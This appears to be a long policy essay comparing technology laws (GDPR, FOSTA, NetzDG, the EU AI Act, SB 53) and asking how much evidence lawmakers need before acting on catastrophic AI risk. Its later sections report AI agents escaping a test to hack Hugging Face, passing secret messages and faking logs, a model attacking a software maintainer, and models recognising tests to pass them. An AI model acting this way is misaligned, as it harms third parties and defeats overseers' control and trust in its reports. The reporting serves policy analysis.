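The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did give people some control over their data. Aridor, Che and Salz found that a company tracking visitors to travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers once the websites had to ask for consent. Organisations must now report serious data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours, and regulators have imposed large fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023.

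Much online tracking continued after the GDPR. In a 2020 paper, Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. Kollnig and colleagues compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the GDPR and found little change in how many contained other companies' trackers.

The problem with the pop-ups was enforcement. Most of them were already illegal, so more careful drafting would not have done much about them. Under a compromise between member states, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. For many American technology firms that country is Ireland, whose authority had far more large cases than it could handle quickly. The EU did not adopt a regulation to speed up these cases until 2025.

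### Sex trafficking: FOSTA

Congress passed the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) in March 2018 by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. The act made running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution a federal crime, and removed websites' Section 230 protection against some trafficking claims. Its main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers had sold children. But the FBI seized Backpage under older laws five days before President Trump signed the act.

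In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence once in three years. No victim had obtained restitution under the law, and a court had dismissed the only claim for damages. Prosecutors told the auditors that they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. The market had scattered across many sites, often hosted abroad, which made it harder to gather evidence. The closure of Backpage would have caused some of this scattering anyway.

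FOSTA clearly deterred websites, an effect that a count of prosecutions cannot measure. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote. But websites also removed lawful material, because "promote or facilitate" was vague enough to make removal the safe choice. Nick Gillespie complains in Reason that the law "strangled aspects of online speech and commerce". A federal appeals court did not adopt a narrower reading of the new crime until 2023.

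Sex workers say they became less safe, because they had used these sites to find and screen clients. Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 of them online for a sex workers' advocacy group in 2020. About 72% said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and not random. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp had earlier found that when Craigslist opened a section for erotic services in a city, the number of women murdered there fell by 10 to 17%. That estimate seems too large, since sex workers are a small minority of murdered women. Some reduction is plausible, but its size is unknown.

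FOSTA's breadth came more from a compromise than from speed. The House had a bill about promoting prostitution, the Senate had one about trafficking, and the House combined them on the day of the vote. The Justice Department warned Congress that same day that part of the combined bill was probably unconstitutional.

### Illegal posts: Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was hurried. The justice minister presented a draft in March 2017, and parliament passed it on 30 June, three months before an election. From January 2018, large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Networks that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million, but they faced no fine for deleting lawful posts. Critics predicted that networks would delete any post that might be unlawful.

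In the first six months, YouTube removed 27% of the items people complained about, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. These figures do not show indiscriminate deletion. However, companies usually checked a post against their own rules first, and the law may have led them to tighten those rules. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a research group that opposes such laws, examined deleted comments on a selection of German Facebook pages and YouTube channels and judged about 99% of them lawful. It could not tell who had deleted them or why. A network may delete lawful spam or insults under its own rules, and would have done so without NetzDG. So there is no reliable estimate of how much lawful speech networks removed because of the act.

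There is better evidence that the act had benefits. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that posts about refugees became less hateful after the act. Anti-refugee crimes fell more in towns where more people followed far-right social media, by about 1% for each standard deviation of exposure. The effect is small, but few studies of internet law have measured any effect on violence.

NetzDG's drafters made an identifiable error by giving users no way to contest a removal. Germany's parliament added an appeal process in 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the law. Other governments copied the original much faster than Germany corrected it. Mchangama and Fiss counted 13 countries with similar laws or proposals by 2019, including Russia and Venezuela, whose courts offered far less protection against misuse than Germany's.

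### The EU AI Act: a law about uses meets a general technology

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most AI products were built for one task. The draft therefore sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, put detailed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and left most others alone. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The same model could screen job applicants, write poems or explain chemistry, and its developer might not know which of these people were using it for.

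Legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023, with the bill nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Negotiators reached a deal in December that kept binding duties but applied the heaviest only to models above a compute threshold.

Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the drafters repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. After they added rules for large models, developers began to get better results by letting a model compute for longer while answering, which a threshold for training compute does not measure. He is right about the pattern, but an act with no chapter on general-purpose models would have missed the most important AI products, so a late and imperfect addition was probably better than none.

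The high-risk rules failed for a different reason. The act states broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce these by April 2025, but they were not ready in time. Many member states were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, gives these two delays as the reasons for postponing the rules.

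On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed delaying most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The delay entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before those duties would have applied. Companies that had spent money to comply on time gained little from it and were worse off than those that had bet on a delay.

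| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI output: systems launched before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
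| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stresses that the omnibus did not suspend duties already in force. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the date of the new ban.

Postponing the deadline by 16 months also increases the number of high-risk systems that may never have to meet the new requirements. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that model without complying, unless the design changes significantly.

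Other amendments correct errors in the act's coverage. The original definition of a "safety component" was so unclear that it could have classified harmless parts of a product as high-risk, so the new one excludes components that serve only convenience or efficiency. The act had also let only developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. The omnibus extends this permission to companies that use those systems and to developers of other AI.

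The most serious omission from the 2021 list of banned practices was "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. It has become one of the clearest harms from generative AI. The new ban covers systems made for this purpose, and general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies to what developers release rather than to their research, so they may still build the technical capability.

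Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk rules achieve, because they have never applied. Their record so far is preparation costs and a missed deadline. The duties on general-purpose models, including one to document each model, have already taken effect.

### Watermarks

The act's duty to mark AI output caused a public dispute in August 2026. The 2021 proposal required people who published a deepfake to disclose it. Negotiators later added a broader duty for providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, so that software can recognise it. The law firm Cobalt notes that the duty came with official guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

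A company can mark text by making its model slightly more likely to choose certain words. In a simple version, a secret key labels half of the possible next words as "favoured" at each step, and the model picks a favoured word 60% of the time instead of 50%. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A marked text of 1,000 such choices would contain about 600 favoured words, and fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would reach that number by chance. A marked text of only 200 choices would contain about 120, and about three in every 1,000 unmarked texts of that length would reach that number by chance. A university that flagged every answer of that length with at least 120 favoured words would wrongly flag about 300 of 100,000 answers that students wrote themselves.

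Anthropic watermarked all of Claude's text worldwide. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, points out that this went beyond the code, which does not require marks on text that a model has only translated, corrected or tidied up. Anthropic said it had no "durable" way to limit the watermark to EU users. Masnick doubts this, since companies often restrict features by country, but accepts that separating edited text from generated text would be complicated. He adds that Google already seemed to be doing something similar.

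Masnick is less worried about statistical errors than about people misusing correct results. A watermark shows that a model produced the words, but not whether a student had it write an essay or a non-native speaker had it correct one, and he expects people hostile to AI to treat both as cheating. He blames the EU for rushing out a law against deepfakes, a threat that in his view "never really materialized".

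The evidence on election deepfakes partly supports him, but sexual deepfakes have done a great deal of harm. He is also wrong about the order of events, because the Commission proposed the act long before chatbots became popular. His complaint is stronger against the later decision to extend marking to text. The main fear was faked images, which a text watermark does not address. It might help detect automated propaganda or spam, but the people producing them can use a model that adds no mark.

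### China's narrow rules

China took the opposite approach from the EU and issued a series of short rules on particular technologies. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. On 25 November 2022 it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated or altered content, which required providers to label it. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. New measures on generative AI were in force by 15 August 2023, less than nine months after China issued the deep synthesis rules.

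Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats this as a case of a regulator moving first and its rules becoming obsolete almost at once. That seems too harsh. The term "deep synthesis" did fall out of use, but the November rules explicitly covered text generation and question-and-answer systems, so China had usable rules for chatbots when they arrived. The 2023 measures kept the labelling duty and added to those rules.

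Regulators also corrected a mistake before it did much damage. Their April 2023 draft required generative AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempts systems that companies do not offer to the public.

Democracies could copy China's narrow rules and frequent revisions, but not all of its speed. The Cyberspace Administration of China can issue binding rules without a legislative vote, and companies have little chance of overturning them in court. The same measures require output to reflect "core socialist values", so a rule may be quick and technically up to date while also serving as censorship.

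### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado legislators introduced their bill on algorithmic discrimination on 10 April 2024 and passed it on 8 May. It required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. The companies also had to assess their systems' effects and let people appeal against adverse decisions.

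When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, he objected that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. American employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination for decades, but small companies found it hard to know what reasonable care meant for software they had bought from someone else. The state was supposed to settle such questions before the law took effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025, postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and then replaced it before that date. The new version drops the general duty of care, relies mainly on notices and explanations, and takes effect in January 2027.

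Four weeks was too short to write a law as broad as Colorado's, and the postponements gave its opponents two years to weaken it. Those causes are hard to separate, because a clearer law might have survived the lobbying, but business groups might have fought any law that made them liable for discrimination. Either way, people in Colorado went without the protection their legislature had promised.

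### Compute thresholds and the models below them

A developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, then multiplying the result by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ that American laws use.

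Lawmakers like such thresholds because they spare small firms and because a developer knows the figure before training ends. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended them as a first filter for models that need closer examination, but not as a measure of danger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier laws are more alike in what they require of developers than in which models they cover.

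In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through trial and feedback. A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models could still exceed 10²⁶.

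Whether a model below that figure escapes depends on the wording of each law.

| Law | What triggers the duties | A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order (2023, revoked in 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Outside, unless biological |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Outside |
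| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ and over $100 million of computing, or a copy "distilled" from such a model for over $5 million | Outside, unless distilled from a covered model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ creates a presumption of systemic risk | Inside |

(To distil a model is to train it on the output of a larger one. New York has since amended its act to follow California's more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027.)

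So most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic probably remains a "frontier developer", because training one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or even starting to, is enough. Its staff would therefore keep their whistleblower protection. But the company has no legal duty to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, or to report a critical safety incident involving it. The law only encourages reports about such models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It would not apply at all to a developer that kept every model below the threshold.

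This is a serious gap in a law whose main purpose is to produce information. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That argument is sound, provided the law applies to the models people need to know about.

California's legislators foresaw part of the problem. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. It does not mention the possibility that a leading company could reach the frontier with less computing power.

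They could also have expected the same performance to need less computing power over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Progress has probably been faster since the estimate.

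The EU's version should age better because the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it poses no systemic risk. This flexibility makes the law less predictable, and the Commission needs enough experts to use its powers well.

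California nearly had something similar. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its thresholds, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's later analysis says that legislators removed this power "to address opposition concerns". Instead, a state department will recommend changes to the legislature each year from 2027. The same amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and limited most types of critical incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

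Within a year, a hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho reports that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the threshold less important.

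Replacing computing power with another measure would not solve the problem by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss could therefore miss many of the most important improvements, just as a law based on computing power misses gains in efficiency.

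### Haste and other causes

Drafting time is a poor guide to how well these laws turned out.

| Law | Time from first draft to passage | An important fault | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Over 4 years | Illegal tracking continued | Weak enforcement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | 3 years | Duties due before standards existed | Fixed dates and late preparation |
| FOSTA | 1 year | Websites removed lawful material | Compromise between two bills |
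| California's SB 53 | 8 months | Leading models fall below a fixed threshold | Lobbying |
| NetzDG | Under 4 months | No appeal for users | Haste |
| Colorado's AI Act | 4 weeks | Companies unsure how to comply | Haste, then lobbying |

Six laws are too few to support statistical conclusions, and these six are well known partly because people complained about them. Still, haste is the most likely cause of the problems in only two cases, and one of those, NetzDG, has some of the best evidence of a benefit. Lawmakers worked on the AI Act for three years and still set dates that depended on standards nobody had written. They could have made the high-risk duties start when the standards were published, but industry, which helps to write the standards, would then have had a reason to delay them.

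Haste and lobbying can also combine. A long process can still end in a rush, as with the FDA's deadlines. SB 53 was before California's legislature for eight months, but the amendments that narrowed it appeared in print only days before the committee hearing on 11 September 2025. The committee's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

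## How much evidence should lawmakers require before acting on catastrophic AI risk?

Courts work to fixed standards of proof. In an English or American civil case, the claimant must usually show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal court convicts only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. Legislatures have no such standard, so their members can vote for a law on little or no evidence. People who disagree about catastrophic AI risk therefore argue about the facts, how much evidence to require, and which side must provide it.

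### Reasons to wait

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with most problems after they appear. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. His main reason is that laws written for worst-case scenarios may also prevent the best outcomes, and nobody will know which inventions they prevented.

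Thierer makes exceptions for some grave harms, including catastrophic and irreversible ones. An AI catastrophe would clearly qualify if it happened, but his rule does not specify how anyone could make a compelling case beforehand.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that probability estimates can justify acting on catastrophic AI risk. They point out that insurers can use records of past accidents and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do. Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median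 "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates cannot justify costly restrictions. But the same objection applies to very low estimates, which a legislature relies on when it ignores a risk because the odds seem to be one in a million.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. Better software security and preparation for pandemics would help whether or not an attacker used AI. The paper argues that restricting dangerous models to a few trusted groups is more fragile, because one leak can defeat the restriction. Building resilience is good advice for most harms, and it requires no agreement on probabilities. However, like the learning from use in Gans's model, it would not help after a permanent loss of control.

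### Governor Newsom's veto

California had to decide how much evidence to require in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut down any model they controlled. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports.

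Newsom (2024) vetoed California's SB 1047 that September, but wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", though he did not say what evidence would be enough.

His more specific objections were about which models the bill covered. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones in the bill, and he objected that it would have imposed strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. The point about small models is somewhat inconsistent with his demand for evidence, because nobody had observed a catastrophe from a small model either.

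### How a demand for evidence can prevent evidence

AI systems improve faster than researchers can collect evidence about their effects, so lawmakers risk either entrenching measures that do not work by acting early or leaving society exposed by waiting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It is close to the Collingridge dilemma, with the added worry that a severe harm might occur before anyone understands the technology. The report is the second edition of a scientific review that governments requested after the Bletchley summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

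Bengio and colleagues distinguish between risks by the quality of the evidence but recommend no particular policy. They found robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media and in cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Using research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to escape human control permanently.

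A legislature that waits for better research may wait a long time, because the companies that would face regulation hold much of the information. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court. If no law requires disclosure, outsiders cannot demonstrate the risk, and legislators can cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to require disclosure.

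Other gaps come from what researchers choose to study. For example, they can count a language model's openly racist statements more easily than they can detect subtler associations between groups and occupations, so a policy based only on existing studies will tend to neglect the subtler harm. Companies also fund or employ many AI researchers. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

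They compare some calls for evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but like the European Environment Agency's collection of missed harms, it omits companies that asked for more evidence and were right.

### Different rules need different evidence

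Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what a developer may do, from process regulation, which governs how the developer does it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty about how dangerous a product is gives lawmakers a reason to require a label, even when it is also a good reason to postpone a ban.

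One paper lists 15 process measures for AI, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a national AI institute.

The standard of proof for a rule should depend on its cost and the share of the risk it removes. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the rule removes, and *C* the rule's yearly cost. The rule is worth having if *p* is greater than *C* / (*rL*).

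Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in losses. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A halt to development that costs $500 billion a year and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%. Two people who put the chance at 0.5% and 5% disagree by a factor of ten, but both should support the reporting rule and oppose the halt.

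These figures are invented, and anyone who puts the chance at 0.01% would reject both rules. The 1% is the weakest number, because a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Still, this is a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, since a cheap rule can be justified without a precise probability.

Developers may object that even process rules are a burden, and that the information these rules produce could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that the information would lead to stricter laws only if it persuaded legislators. The first reply is less convincing for small companies, which have made fewer promises and have fewer staff to do the paperwork.

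### "Trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any bill, but they argued that legislators should count simulations, tests that try to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. They remark that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

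That comparison makes the evidence on AI look stronger than it is. Physicists had a well-tested theory of what a nuclear weapon would do, and Narayanan and Kapoor say no such theory exists for an AI takeover. The comparison is more persuasive for dangers that researchers can partly measure. Bommasani and colleagues report that, after the veto, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic added safeguards to a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. They advise policymakers to look at marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine.

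Under an approach called "trust but verify", companies use their own expertise to manage risks and publish what they do, and outsiders check it. The outsiders need legal protection because researchers who test a model's safeguards usually have to make it break its own rules. This violates most companies' terms of service and can lead to a lost account or a lawsuit. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbour" for such work done in good faith.

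Researchers who disagree about catastrophic AI risk support laws of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency rules, to reduce uncertainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which records points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

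### SB 53 in practice

California's SB 53 was the first major American attempt to put this approach into law. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

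*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information for later laws. But the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

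The first public dispute came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this. Because of the law, the watchdog at least had a written promise to compare with the company's conduct. But the company writes the framework itself and can make it harder to break by keeping it vague.

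That summer, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with some of the usual safeguards off. Groups of AI agents, about 700 in total, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do either.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why this hack apparently fell outside SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On 10 August a state emergency official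 told legislators that the hack did not meet the threshold.

Later that month, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The evidence of deception is now much stronger than it looked when the official testified. The rule is also flawed, because a company needs the results of an investigation to know whether it must file the report that might prompt that investigation.

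The investigation was voluntary. OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents that SB 53 also did not cover. So the most important evidence from the law's first year came from an investigation and disclosures that the law did not require.

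Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, with brief reports for most events and detailed ones for the worst. They also want developers to meet minimum standards for risk assessment. Otherwise, a duty to report assessment findings would reward companies for not looking for risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

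The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. According to CalMatters (2025), people cannot obtain them through public records requests, and the state will not publish its first summary until 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as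 often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong and that the bill would have covered the OpenAI intrusion. The incidents refute the claim that uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents was science fiction, but they did not cause the mass deaths that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

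It is also unclear whether SB 1047 would have required a report. The bill counted a model acting in ways that no user had requested as an incident only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument as under SB 53. The bill's annual audits might have helped more, if an auditor had noticed that the test environment was insecure.

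The intrusion also partly supports the case for resilience. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. But a less capable victim might not have noticed the attack, and OpenAI, which was supposed to be supervising the agents, had failed to contain them.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

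Developers are trying to remove the limitation that made the models of July 2026 safe, which is a reason to worry about later models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had concluded its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place.

Tests may also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and dangerous ones pass 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. A law that requires more tests would then add little knowledge unless researchers also found ways to check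 what models do when they do not detect a test.

### The political response

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Building these tools requires less evidence than slowing down immediately. In September, Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call.

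After Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, for example by making compliance too expensive for small rivals. The accusation is a good reason to examine who would bear the cost of each rule, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. People inside the companies know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, but they also have money at stake, so their warnings are a reason to let independent investigators in and cannot replace an independent investigation.

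Trump's position changed several times. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence. By early November he said he did not "mind guardrails" if they kept the United States well ahead of China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

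The OpenAI intrusion was already public when Trump spoke of a hoax, so it does not explain why he later softened. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, by contrast, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said that Congress was the better place to regulate AI. Disputes about who should regulate, and who would profit, can evidently continue after a dispute about evidence is settled.

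### Which catastrophes have warning signs?

By late 2026, precursors to several tail risks had been observed. These were smaller events or test results that share part of the feared catastrophe's mechanism. None of the catastrophes themselves had been observed in full.

| Tail risk | What people have observed | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic cyberattack | AI agents have broken into outside companies' systems, and criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks | That an AI-led attack would kill many people or disable essential services for long |
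| Permanent loss of control | Agents have evaded restrictions, coordinated with one another and falsified records | That a system could resist every attempt to stop it, and would try to |
| Biological attack | Models do well on expert tests, and developers have been unable to rule out that they could help novices | That a model's help would overcome the practical difficulty of making and using a weapon |
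| Runaway self-improvement | Developers use AI to speed up their own research | That AI could take over the whole process and improve faster than people could supervise |

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where it already supports some substantive rules. A legislature could require developers to isolate dangerous tests properly and to warn victims when containment fails. Both rules respond to something that has happened, so they don't depend on a forecast about extinction.

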